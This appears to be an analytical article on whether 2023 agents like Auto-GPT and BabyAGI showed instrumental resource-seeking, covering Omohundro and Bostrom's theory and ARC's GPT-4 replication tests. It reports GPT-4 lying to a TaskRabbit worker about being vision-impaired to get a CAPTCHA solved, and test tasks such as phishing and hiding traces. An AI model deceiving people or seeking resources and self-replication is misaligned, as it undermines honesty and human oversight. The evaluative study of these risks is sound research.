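# Resource-seeking in Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT: what the 2023 agent runs showed

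## Language models run in loops, and the theory of instrumental goals

Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT were early experiments with autonomous AI agents in March and April 2023. Auto-GPT was an open-source program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was a much shorter program that used the same basic idea. ChaosGPT was an anonymous user's run of Auto-GPT with the goal of destroying humanity. All three repeatedly called an OpenAI language model, either GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, and used its output to determine their next step. Reports soon followed of agents that pursued money, started other agents and, in the ChaosGPT run, made plans against humanity.

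The reports got attention partly because they seemed to confirm a prediction. For about fifteen years, a few researchers had argued that capable AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves almost regardless of the task people gave them. It is not clear that the 2023 runs are evidence for this. Some users had explicitly asked the agents to make money. Language models also learn from a lot of fiction and argument about dangerous AI, which they can continue on request, and people tend to post the runs that make a good story.

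### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and returns more text. It cannot open a web page or save a file, and it keeps nothing between one call and the next. To make an agent, programmers wrap the model in an ordinary program, called scaffolding or an agent loop. The programmer Simon Willison settled on this definition in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

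Suppose a user wants to know when the town library closes on Saturdays and wants the answer saved in a file. The program first assembles a system prompt, the fixed text sent with every call to the model. This prompt contains a role (perhaps research assistant), the goal, and a list of commands for searching the web, opening a page, writing a file and finishing. It also specifies the format of the model's reply, usually a line or two of reasoning followed by one command.

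The model outputs a plan to search for the opening hours, followed by a search command with a few keywords. So far this is only text. A parser, which is code that looks for a command name and its argument, then picks out the search command. (If the parser can't read the output, the program calls the model again with an error message.) The program runs the search, adds the results below everything written so far, and sends all of it to the model in a new call. The model then proposes opening the library's page. After a few more rounds, it writes the file and issues the command to finish.

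Long runs also require storage, because a model can take in only so much text per call. The program saves older material and puts back whatever seems relevant to the current step. Programmers call this memory, though the model itself remembers nothing between calls and can't use any older material the program leaves out.

Real prompts from the period follow this plan closely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model's release in March 2023, includes a prompt that an outside tester used to look for a purchasable alternative to a leukemia drug. The prompt lists six tools, including a patent search, email and an order form for chemicals, and sets out a cycle of thought, action and observation that can repeat any number of times. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, from January 2026, still describes such a loop as the core of every AI agent.

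In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes used research as an example of what the loop adds. A plain model can summarize what it already contains, but with tools it can also identify a missing fact, look it up, and use the answer to choose its next step. If the program has a command for it, the model can also delegate part of the job to a subagent, which is another instance of itself.

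The agent's goal is a sentence in the prompt, which the program sends to the model again on every call. A goal that seems to persist for hours in the log may persist only because of this repetition. The command list is also a kind of suggestion, so it is not very surprising to find many subagents in the log if the list includes "start a subagent".

### Why unrelated goals might lead to the same subgoals

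In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still be harmful. He said that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so a drive need not involve any urge or feeling.

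The standard illustration is a chess robot, which Omohundro used in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot's goal is to play chess, and it picks the actions most likely to achieve that goal. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. It will also seek resources (space, time, matter and energy), because they help with almost any goal. A goal that mentions only chess gives the robot no reason to care whom it harms in getting them.

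A rough formula shows why agents with different goals can have similar reasons to keep running and gain resources. Let *s* be the chance that the agent is still running when it needs to act, and *p*(*r*) the chance that it then succeeds with resources *r*. Its overall chance of success is about *s* × *p*(*r*), whether the goal is chess or something else. Raising *s* improves that chance, and so does raising *r*, as long as *p* is still increasing and getting the extra resources doesn't use up more than it brings in. An agent has little reason to seek more resources for a small job it already has the means to do, because *p* is then nearly flat.

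The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive", pointing out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so serves most of what they want.

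The best-known illustration of the thesis predates it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (a mind far better than the best humans in practically every field) whose top goal, through its programmers' mistake, is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the whole planet, and then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Asking for a fixed number of paperclips may not prevent this. Bostrom notes in a footnote to his 2012 paper that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on acquiring resources forever to keep checking the count, provided it gives up nothing it cares about by doing so.

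That proviso is one of several limits in the paper that popular retellings tend to omit. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognize useful instrumental goals, which is why Bostrom concentrated on superintelligence. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that lack easy ways to get them or face equally strong competitors. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. Even when an agent has reasons to pursue instrumental goals and recognizes those reasons, its specific actions remain hard to predict.

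Others rejected the first step. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objected that a program's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. That seems right for an ordinary chess program, which considers moves on a board and has no representation of its own power switch. The objection is weaker for a language model in a loop, whose "search space" is more or less anything people write about, including power switches and bank accounts. But Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about agents that choose actions by how well they serve a goal, and in 2023 it was far from obvious that GPT-4 with a goal in its prompt was such an agent.

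### The test of GPT-4 before its release

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions of it to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Barnes led the evaluations team, ARC Evals. ARC tried to find out whether the model, run in such a loop, could acquire resources and replicate on its own. ARC Evals used "autonomous replication" to mean that an AI could survive on a cloud server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

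OpenAI described the set-up as a simple loop that let GPT-4 run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC asked whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people through the odd-job website TaskRabbit. ARC simulated the results of steps that could do real harm. For example, an email meant for a target went to a researcher, who wrote the reply.

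In the preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Barnes gave the example of a phishing campaign: the model could list the steps but would send the email before building the fake website it linked to. Its knowledge read more like a blog post warning potential victims than a working plan. The result is limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. The result also covers only one model at one time. TakeOverBench's *RepliBench* page, which tracks a later test with 86 tasks in much the same skills, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 68%.

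People remembered one episode. According to OpenAI, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer.

The fuller log, which the testers published later as ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows that the prompt set replication and resource acquisition as the overall objective and assigned the specific task of hiring a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. It also supplied a TaskRabbit login, a fake name and a debit card with $250. A researcher acted as the web browser. When the model met a CAPTCHA while trying to get into the new account, it proposed delegating the puzzle to another instance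 of itself, which could not have seen it either. The researcher deleted that proposal and added a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model came up with the excuse about eyesight itself, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time the answer arrived, and the researcher stopped the run.

None of this was improper, because ARC was looking for an upper bound on what the model could do. Barnes said the team was trying to see whether they could cause the model to do something. The tests therefore measured ability and give little evidence of what GPT-4 would pursue without being asked.

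### Four questions to ask of a run

The TaskRabbit log shows how much can hang on details that a summary leaves out. Four questions bring out most of them.

A subgoal that seems to be the agent's own may have been in the prompt, which here includes the role, the listed resources and the commands. For example, an agent asked to plan a birthday party might start looking for sponsors because the program's code tells it, on every task, to look for ways to raise funds. The user never typed that instruction and may not know it is there. A screenshot of the run would be striking to anyone who hadn't read the code.

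One test is whether the subgoal served the final goal. Suppose an agent asked to translate a menu into French announces that it must first acquire more computing power. One call to the model would translate the menu, so the extra computing power wouldn't help. The announcement is more likely to be role-play, meaning output that continues a character or genre the prompt suggests, whether or not any stable goal lies behind it, since AIs want computing power in a great many stories. Role-play is especially hard to rule out in the BabyAGI run that was asked for as many paperclips as possible, because Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment is widely discussed on the internet.

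An agent can easily write a goal into its plan, so it matters more whether the agent acts on that goal and persists. Suppose another agent has to compile a list of local birds. It writes "secure funding" as step one of its plan, searches for birds on the next call, and never mentions funding again. The goal would mean more if the agent applied for a grant, was refused, and was still trying other funders twenty calls later.

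A published run may have been chosen because it was unusual. Suppose the bird-lover starts that agent two hundred times, and it asks for its own bank account only once. If that is the run that goes online, readers will think the behavior is typical. Careful organizations also select their examples. OpenAI stated that those in its system card were "cherry picked" to illustrate particular risks.

The TaskRabbit run gives mixed evidence on these questions. The prompt included pursuing resources and hiring a human, but it may not have included the lie. The lie served the task, and the model acted on it at once, though only in a single message. ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of the opening prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether anything in it hinted at secrecy. The episode is fair evidence that GPT-4 could come up with a deceptive step toward an assigned goal, but it doesn't show that GPT-4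 wanted resources for its own purposes.

By the same reasoning, an agent told to make money provides little evidence for the thesis when it seeks money, because simple obedience and instrumental reasoning both make that behavior nearly certain. A better test would be an agent told to book a flight with a card that is £40 short of the fare. It might work out that it can't pay, list an old voucher for resale, and try a second site when the first one rejects it. Simple obedience would rarely produce that behavior. If we expected it in, say, 30% of runs from an agent that reasons instrumentally and 1% from one that doesn't, observing it would multiply the odds on instrumental reasoning by thirty. The shortfall matters because if the card covered the fare, seeking money would do little for the booking, and role-play would again be a serious candidate explanation. Even with the shortfall, the test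 would show only modest, sensible resource-seeking, far from the unlimited kind in the paperclip story. Entrepreneur-GPT, the March 2023 prototype of Auto-GPT, provides only weak evidence because its prompt told it to increase its net worth.

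## Entrepreneur-GPT: the March 2023 prototype told to increase its net worth

Toran Bruce Richards announced Entrepreneur-GPT on Twitter on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces the thread, in which he called the project an experiment to give GPT-4 autonomy and see whether it could "thrive in the Human business world". He had hardly any followers, which he thought would make the experiment a true test of whether the model could survive on its own merits.

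Richards had studied games development in Edinburgh and then run a small business that adapted video-game technology for other industries. AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards* lists a gravity simulator and a virtual-reality game among his early projects. In OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), he said the idea behind Auto-GPT was that a language model's output is a reasonable imitation of a single "thought", and that ordinary programming techniques, especially those used in games, can chain such thoughts into a "mind". He also said it wasn't fair to say he had built Auto-GPT in a month, since it grew out of many earlier projects. He gave this account after the program had become famous, and the March 2023 prototype was much more modest than the "mind" he described.

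His first tweet named two inspirations. One was Jackson Fall, who had just given GPT-4 a $100 budget to make money with and offered to act as its human liaison. The stunt started the "HustleGPT" craze, which Mollman (2023) wrote about that week in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*. The other was the risk assessment of GPT-4, meaning ARC's tests of its ability to replicate and acquire resources. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) treats this ability as a form of power-seeking.

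Richards did not say what he took from those tests. But his prompt told GPT-4 to make money and let it start further GPT-4 instances, two of the main parts of ARC's set-up. Part of the reason these agents went after money and started other agents, which people later found eerie, is that their design was inspired by a test for that behavior.

### What the prompt asked for

Copies of the project's repository preserve several versions of the prompt, logs of the runs and the first scripts. The prompt at the start of the third log describes the model as "Entrepreneur-GTP" (Richards misspelled GPT throughout), an AI designed to run businesses autonomously "with the sole goal of increasing your net worth". The model must make its decisions without seeking help from the user, and it should play to its strengths as a language model and choose simple strategies with no legal complications.

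A list of goals follows. The first is again to increase net worth, and the second is to develop and manage businesses autonomously. The constraints are a 6,000-word memory limit and, again, no user assistance.

Twelve commands follow. The model can search Google, check the news, check notifications or email, and get a summary of a web page or YouTube video. Three commands add, delete or overwrite entries in long-term memory, and two let it register accounts and click around on websites. It can also start a GPT-4 instance with a name and prompt of its choice, view the running instances, and kill them.

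Under "resources", Richards listed internet access, memory, file storage, popular websites and "GTP-4 instances for text generation". In a section on performance evaluation, he asked the model to review the growth of its net worth periodically. In a section on collaboration, he suggested seeking advice from other AI instances. Overall, the prompt describes other instances as things the model can start, manage and consult, and as resources it owns.

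The rest of the prompt mostly specified the format of replies. Each reply had to contain a command, along with the model's thoughts, its reasoning, a brief long-term plan and some "constructive self-criticism". Richards also supplied Gmail, Twitter, GitHub and Substack accounts.

An earlier version of the prompt began with a current balance of $100. Its instructions on independence were also blunter: the user would do nothing to help the model, and the model must never offer options, only final decisions. Richards removed the balance when he rewrote the prompt, so the agent in the third log had instructions to review the growth of its net worth but no figure for it.

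Richards used the words "sole goal", which made money the agent's final goal rather than an instrumental one. The agent's search for money can therefore be explained entirely by its following its instructions.

### Richards as the program's "body"

In the prototype, Richards read the model's commands and carried them out himself. The released Auto-GPT had code for this. He wrote in the Twitter thread that he would do only very simple tasks for the agent and would refuse a command like "Make a website homepage". "I will simply be its body," he added. He also planned to restart the program many times, with tweaks.

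The repository's history fits this. Just after the third log, Richards added the first script that called GPT-4 automatically, which he described as the beginnings of an autonomous loop. The script waited for a person to type a message on every turn and could not carry out any commands. A later version could recognize commands, but the functions behind them were placeholders. A request for a Google search only returned a line of text announcing the search, and a request for a new GPT-4 instance did not start one. Even the memory command failed if the model used it exactly as the prompt listed it, because the code used a different name for it.

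In the third log, Richards ran the loop by hand. He read the model's reply, did what it asked (or declined to), and typed or pasted the result. When the model saved something to memory, he usually pasted the whole prompt again with the new entry at the bottom. The agent kept trying to increase its net worth because he kept pasting that goal back in. He probably did this in an ordinary chat window, though this isn't clear from the log.

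### The third log

The model began with a Google search for simple and profitable online business ideas. Richards pasted in three results, and the model requested a summary of the first, an article with 18 ideas. The summary mentioned only five: online shops, virtual assistance, online teaching, mobile apps and affiliate marketing (recommending other companies' products for a commission). The model saved these five to memory under the label "18 profitable online business ideas".

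Its next command was "Evaluate and select ideas". That command was not on the list, and Richards answered that it was unknown. The model seems to have taken the name from the plan it had to include in every reply, which had contained an item with exactly that wording from the start.

The model then wrote that, since there was no specific command for evaluating ideas, it would use its own reasoning to choose the best one, but it stopped without choosing. It delegated the choice only after Richards typed "NEXT COMMAND". The model started a new GPT-4 instance, named it "Idea_Selection", and asked it to pick the most suitable idea from long-term memory based on profitability, simplicity, scalability and the absence of legal complications. The instance answered "Blogging with affiliate marketing."

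The model saved this choice, then repeated its mistake by issuing another item from its plan as a command, "Develop and implement blogging with affiliate marketing strategy". Richards rejected that too. The model then went straight to a second instance and asked for a step-by-step strategy for a successful blog. It received ten steps of fairly standard advice, including choosing a niche, buying a domain name, building an email list and placing affiliate links in the posts, and saved the headings.

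It started the third instance without a failed command beforehand. This instance's task was to find a profitable niche, and it suggested "Indie Entrepreneurship", a blog of practical advice for people starting small businesses. The agent was to earn money by advising entrepreneurs, although it had no customers, money or business experience.

The model then issued a command to register an account with the username IndieEntrepreneurshipGPT, but left out the website, which the command also required. Richards reported that he had registered "Indiepreneur-GPT" on Substack, the newsletter platform. The model saved the account to memory, but when Richards pasted the prompt again, the prompt's memory section contained neither the account nor the niche. The model saved both again in a single entry.

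In its last reply, the agent gave no command. It wrote that it was now aware of its goals, constraints, resources and long-term memory, and put "None" under self-criticism. The log then ends with four empty entries, two for each side. The agent had a name for a blog and a plan for running it, but it had not published a post or earned anything.

The log contains sixteen replies from the model, including twelve valid commands. Six commands saved notes to the model's own memory, three started GPT-4 instances, and the other three were the search, the summary and the registration. Only the registration changed anything outside the conversation, and Richards chose the site and altered the name for it.

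### How much of this was delegation?

These three instances were subagents only in a loose sense. According to Richards's earlier prompt, the text an instance generated would be returned to the main model. In the third log, each instance received one request and gave one answer. Nothing suggests that any of them had commands, a memory or a goal that lasted beyond the answer, and they did not start instances of their own.

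It is also unclear what information the first instance had. The request referred to ideas "in the long-term memory", which a fresh copy of GPT-4 could not have seen unless Richards pasted them in, and blogging was not one of the five ideas stored there. Richards may have given the instance more context than the log records, or the instance may have produced a stock suggestion. The agent had also decided to start a blog in the earlier run, so perhaps GPT-4 tended to recommend blogging to anyone who wanted an easy online business.

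That earlier run also used instances, so those in the third log were not the project's first. The agent had settled on a personal-finance blog called FinanceGPT, also on Substack, and used one new instance after another to write posts on topics such as short-term government bond funds. Richards eventually suggested leaving the posts and returning to them later, although the prompt ruled out any help from the user. The model accepted the suggestion, searched for ways to promote a finance blog, and had an instance draft an email asking the owner of a popular blog if it could write a guest post. Richards saved the draft to a file, with the balance still at $100.

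Richards's small interventions affected both runs. In one, he interrupted a series of blog posts that might otherwise have continued for some time. In the other, the model said it would think the problem through by itself, but he demanded a command, which led directly to the first new instance. These interventions were not improper in a hobbyist's open experiment, but they make "GPT-4 ran a business on its own and began to delegate" a poor description of what happened.

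### Putting the four questions to the run

Richards's prompt contained both things that make the run sound like resource-seeking. He set net worth as the goal and offered GPT-4 instances as a command and as a resource. He also told the agent twice not to seek assistance. Without knowing this, a reader who saw only the replies might wonder whether the agent never asked its user for advice or money because it was avoiding human oversight. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar correction to the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker.

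The prompt had no instructions on when to delegate, so the model made that choice itself. After each rejected command, it found a listed command that would do roughly the same job, which shows a small amount of means-end reasoning.

Starting a new GPT-4 instance was the only one of the twelve commands that produced new writing on request. Delegating the ten-step strategy was close to the obvious move, because the reply format had no natural place for a long document. Delegating the choice of a business idea, which came first, was less necessary. The model could have picked one of the five ideas itself and saved the choice to memory with a command it had already used, and the new instance was presumably no better at judging business ideas. This first delegation served the goal but added very little, and it looks more like a response to the requirement to issue a command than an attempt to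 gain capacity.

The model's stated reasons are also weak evidence of why it made this choice. It wrote that an instance would help it evaluate the ideas according to its criteria, but Richards had required a line of reasoning with every reply, so the model would have written one whether or not the choice was deliberate.

On persistence the evidence is mixed. The agent stuck with the blog once it had chosen it, and two rejected commands did not stop it. In the earlier run, a link to an article on promotion led to a missing page, and the model searched for the correct address on its next turn. Yet it showed no persistence about money as such. In the third log it never asked what its net worth was, although the prompt told it to review the figure. The strategy it saved included a domain and hosting, which cost money, and the agent had no balance. That was a natural opening for instrumental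 reasoning about funds, rather like the traveler's card that falls short of the fare. The model neither raised the problem nor looked for a way around it. (The Substack account made a paid domain less urgent, but that was Richards's doing.)

GPT-4 may have failed to seek funds because it didn't connect a heading in its notes with its lack of cash. The log also ends before the lack of cash would have blocked anything. Still, the run shows no drive to acquire money, so any evidence of a drive for resources would have to come from the instances.

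Richards selected the run himself, and he had said that he would restart the program often and adjust it each time. The third log is therefore one of several attempts under changing prompts, and three instances in one run are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would have delegated under other conditions. But nobody would have picked this log for its drama, and Richards left in the rejected commands, the mangled memory and the ending in which nothing happens. That makes the log more trustworthy than a viral screenshot, even though he wanted an audience and asked people to follow the thread for updates.

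A model that reasons about resources might start an instance at these points in 90% of runs, while a model that merely picks the nearest match from a list of commands might do it in 70%. These numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, each delegation is only weak evidence that the model was reasoning about resources. A more informative version of the experiment would have been easy to run. It would have removed every mention of other instances from the prompt, rejected the same two invented commands, and recorded what the model tried next. A request for a second copy of GPT-4 would then have been surprising and worth reporting.

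### From one business to any task

Richards soon widened the project, and on 30 March he posted a demonstration under the name Auto-GPT with the message "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!", according to Know Your Meme. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, says Richards uploaded the program to GitHub that day. His original thread had already linked to a public repository, so 30 March is probably when the general-purpose version appeared.

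By the time Richards wrote the first scripts, he had added a third goal, to grow the agent's Twitter account. *AutoGPT's Prompt*, a user's short note from 19 April 2023, reproduces the text that the program sent to GPT-4. That text still begins with Entrepreneur-GPT and lists net worth, Twitter growth and multiple businesses as the goals. A user who left it in place and then watched the agent pursue money or followers could easily have mistaken goals from Richards's old business experiment for the model's own.

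## BabyAGI and the request for as many paperclips as possible

HustleGPT, which had helped inspire Entrepreneur-GPT, was also the main inspiration for BabyAGI. Yohei Nakajima watched people on Twitter carry out a chatbot's business advice and wondered whether the work could be done without them.

### From HustleGPT to a program with no person in it

Jackson Greathouse Fall, the designer who started HustleGPT, had first tried with a friend to make ChatGPT "go rogue", he recalled in an interview with Mercury, a financial company that serves startups. His first prompt described a ruthless, cunning robot with no moral compass and no fear of the law, and the model refused.

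A milder prompt worked when Fall entered it on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4's release. In the opening, printed in Fortune (2023), Fall told the model it was "an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and the sole goal of turning that into as much money as possible. Fall ruled out manual labor and anything illegal, according to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, and the model proposed an affiliate-marketing site for sustainable products. Fall went from fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers to more than 96,000, and other people began their own attempts with $100.

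Nakajima gave his fullest account of what happened next some months later, in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview titled *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*. He had wanted to try HustleGPT himself but thought he was too busy. He noticed that the participants were mostly doing whatever ChatGPT told them to do, so he challenged himself to remove the person and build "an autonomous startup founder" in a weekend. He coded as a hobby, often with ChatGPT writing the code, and by his count this was about his seventieth small AI project.

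He modeled the program on his own working day. He starts at the top of a task list, adds new tasks as he finishes old ones and as emails arrive, and occasionally reorders the list. He reasoned that a founder probably works in much the same way.

Nakajima posted a video of the prototype on Twitter on 28 March and recalled that it quickly reached about a million impressions. He also had GPT-4 use the program's code to write an article about it, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* (2023). Kahn reported that a friend who saw the post came up with the name "babyAGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Nakajima made clear he wasn't claiming to have built. He then released a cut-down version as open source, with 105 lines of code excluding comments and blank lines.

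### Three prompts in a loop

BabyAGI sends the model three different prompts in turn. LangChain, a company whose software helps programmers connect language models to other programs, published its own implementation with the prompts in full, in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*. In outline, the program does this:

```
tasks = ["Make a todo list"]

repeat:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
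    related = names of up to 5 earlier tasks, from memory
    result  = MODEL(objective, related, task)           # execute
    save result to memory, labeled with the task's name
    new     = MODEL(objective, task, result, tasks)     # create
    tasks   = MODEL(objective, tasks + new)             # reorder
```

In the first call, the program prompts the model to perform one task in light of the objective. In the second, it gives the model the result and requests new tasks that don't overlap with those still waiting. In the third, it instructs the model to tidy and order the list without removing anything. The program then starts again with the new first item, and keeps going unless the user has limited the number of rounds.

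The memory is a vector database. Software converts each result into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Nakajima stored the vectors in Pinecone, a commercial service. Before each task, LangChain's version searches the database for the results closest in meaning to the objective, but gives the model only the names of the tasks that produced them. For example, the prompt might list gathering temperature data as a completed task without including the temperatures.

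LangChain's sample run, where the objective is a weather report for San Francisco, shows the effects of this. The program was not connected to any weather data, but the model wrote that it had gathered the forecast, with a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. On the next task it cited "the data I have gathered" and gave a range of 60 to 70. It had made up both forecasts, and the second call had no access to the first answer.

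LangChain described BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Nakajima also said that his program's output was all language. (The article GPT-4 wrote for him describes the system as interacting with its environment through LangChain, but that may just be GPT-4's summary of what LangChain is for.) Kahn introduced BabyAGI to *Fortune*'s readers as software that could take actions across the internet, but explained later in the article that other developers' versions could do this and Nakajima's original could not.

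Even with a tool, the loop had trouble finishing. A second LangChain guide, *BabyAGI*, includes a run with a working web search and the objective of writing a short weather report. The first task was to make a to-do list, but the model responded with a short weather report. A person would have stopped there, but the program continued for nine more rounds. The list grew from eight tasks to twelve in a single round as the model added historical comparisons and graphs it couldn't draw. It looked up the past month's average wind speed twice and got two different answers.

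BabyAGI kept going because one prompt called for new tasks after every result, another prohibited deleting any, and no part of the program checked whether the job was done. Someone who saw only the growing task list might think instead of Bostrom's agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips.

### A startup, a better world and paperclips

Nakajima recalled three objectives from those first days. The first was to start a company, in one case a mobile health company, and the model produced tasks on the business model, fundraising, hiring and competitors. After people on Twitter asked whether the program could do anything else, he told it to make the world a better place, and it began listing ways to do so. He then asked it for as many paperclips as possible.

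The fundraising task is the closest thing to resource-seeking in the three runs. As far as we know, the objective didn't mention raising money, and money would help a startup. But almost every guide to founding a company has a section on fundraising, so a model could produce the task by continuing a familiar kind of document. The program also had no way to ask anyone for money, so we can't tell whether it would have persisted.

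The theory of instrumental convergence suggests that an agent asked for as many paperclips as possible would seek steel, factories, money or computing power. According to Nakajima, BabyAGI's output began with a statement that the objective was "actually kind of dangerous", and its first task was to create safety protocols.

In *AI #5*, at the end of March 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz commented on a post that is very probably this one, though he didn't name Nakajima and called the program AgentExecutor, the name of a LangChain component. He pointed out that the instruction didn't include the word "safely", and was glad the agent had quickly picked up on the "unfortunate implications". He added that a follow-up in the same thread gave the agent the task of preventing an apocalypse.

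Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and at about this time he wrote in *Time* that a proposed moratorium on training models stronger than GPT-4 did not go far enough. Nakajima remembered that somebody tagged Yudkowsky, who said that starting with safety protocols was better than what most big AI companies did, and shared the post. Nakajima then received opposite advice from people who feared AI and people who wanted it to go faster. Yudkowsky's reaction is hard to judge from a remark paraphrased from memory, but it sounds more like criticism of the companies than praise for the program.

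Nakajima said he thought the first runs came before GPT-4 was released. They can't have, because he got the idea from HustleGPT, which started the day after GPT-4 came out. He may have meant that his program was still calling an older model. It isn't certain which model wrote the safety task, but GPT-4 is the better guess because the article written from his code names GPT-4 throughout.

The protocols also probably would not have made anything safer. If the prototype's memory worked like LangChain's version, the prompts for later calls would have included the name of the completed task, something like "create safety protocols", but not the protocols themselves. The prompt for creating new tasks would have included the text once, straight after the model wrote it. The program would not have checked later tasks against it.

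### Why safety came first

One possible explanation is the paperclip story itself, which is common in the text these models learn from. The article GPT-4 wrote for Nakajima has a section on worst cases that retells the story, along with a variant about "squiggles", and credits Yudkowsky with the original idea. (Nakajima may have asked for that section, perhaps because of this run.) A model with these associations could easily follow the request with a warning, as most people who write about paperclip maximizers do.

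But the same texts describe the maximizer, so they could equally have led to a plan for seizing the world's steel. The role given in the prompt may determine which kind of response appears. Soon after GPT-4's release, another user told it in an ordinary chat that it was "PaperclipGPT" and that its only goal was to maximize production. Its first reply was a bland manufacturing plan to assess the raw materials, automate, hire, and perhaps acquire other companies. GPT-4's replies included ethical warnings only after the user announced that half the world was now paperclips. So even with GPT-4, mentioning paperclips doesn't reliably produce a response that starts with safety. BabyAGI's prompts, at least in LangChain's version, describe the model as an AI doing a task for a team, which gives it more room to comment on the objective as an outsider.

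Safety training may also explain the safety protocols. OpenAI had trained its chat models to refuse harmful requests and to add cautions, and Fall had run into this when he asked for a robot with no moral compass. If this training produced the protocols, other alarming objectives should produce them too. But an unlimited objective isn't necessarily alarming. Fall's milder prompt asked for as much money as possible, which has the same form as Nakajima's request, and GPT-4 responded with a website about sustainable products. That comparison is some evidence that the mention of paperclips, rather than the phrase "as many as possible", led to the protocols, though it is only one case, in a different set-up, and Fall had already excluded illegal schemes.

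The two explanations can both be true. Training text may have supplied the association with danger, and safety training may have made the model more likely to write it down.

Chance is another possible explanation. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same objective can lead to different first tasks. BabyAGI also tends to magnify early differences, because the program gives the model each result and prompts it for new tasks based on that result. One sentence about danger in the first result could lead the model to fill the list with safety tasks. If only one run in twenty began this way, someone who started ten runs would still have about a 40% chance of getting at least one such run to post. Nothing suggests that Nakajima ran the paperclip objective ten times. But he chose a famous objective for an audience that knew the story, and a list that began with an ordinary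 task, such as finding a wire supplier, would probably not have reached Yudkowsky.

Whatever the cause, the run shouldn't count as evidence that such agents are safe. Mowshowitz noticed that the safety task was not in the objective, and it did nothing to increase the number of paperclips. A careful reader would have suspected role-play if the program had written that it must seize the world's computers, and should be just as suspicious of reassuring output. The run is also weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because the program had no actions to choose from.

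### What a disguised objective would show

At the time, Mowshowitz suggested following up to see whether it took paperclips to alert the AI, or whether any maximalist goal would, "or even better any goal at all".

BabyAGI suits this experiment well because the interesting part is the first task list, which takes only a few model calls to produce. One could run the program a hundred times each with "make as many paperclips as possible" and "make as many coat hangers as possible", keeping the model and its settings the same. Coat hangers are also made of bent wire, but they don't have a similar role in stories about the end of the world. A third set of runs could ask for 500 coat hangers.

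If 60 of the paperclip runs began with safety and only 3 of the coat-hanger runs did, the model would be responding mainly to the famous paperclip story. If 60 runs in each of the two unlimited sets began with safety and almost none in the third did, the result would be more impressive, because the model would be responding to the feature that worried Bostrom, a goal with no upper limit. If safety came first in all three sets, including the one that asked for only 500, the most likely explanation would be a general tendency toward caution. If it came first in no more than a few runs in any set, the result Nakajima posted was probably a fluke.

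The experimenter should also count how often the lists include money, materials or computing power. If these appeared much more often for paperclips than for coat hangers, that would point to role-play, since making either product takes about the same resources. If they appeared equally often for both products, but more often when the order was unlimited than when it was for 500, the model would at least be adjusting its plans to the size of the goal.

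Even this would only test planning, and any sensible list for making coat hangers will include buying wire. Testing whether an agent pursues resources requires working commands and a real shortage, as in the flight-booking example. Other developers soon connected BabyAGI to the internet, and Auto-GPT came with working commands.

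## Auto-GPT after its release: subagents, money and compute

The version of Auto-GPT that Richards released on 30 March 2023 automated the work he had done by hand for the prototype. Users entered a name, a role and up to five goals. Anyone who left these blank got Entrepreneur-GPT and its business goals.

In early April, Auto-GPT's project page still described a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". By mid-April, the description had changed to "whatever goal you set", but the 18 April prompt in *AutoGPT's Prompt* still contained the business goals.

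### Approval and continuous mode

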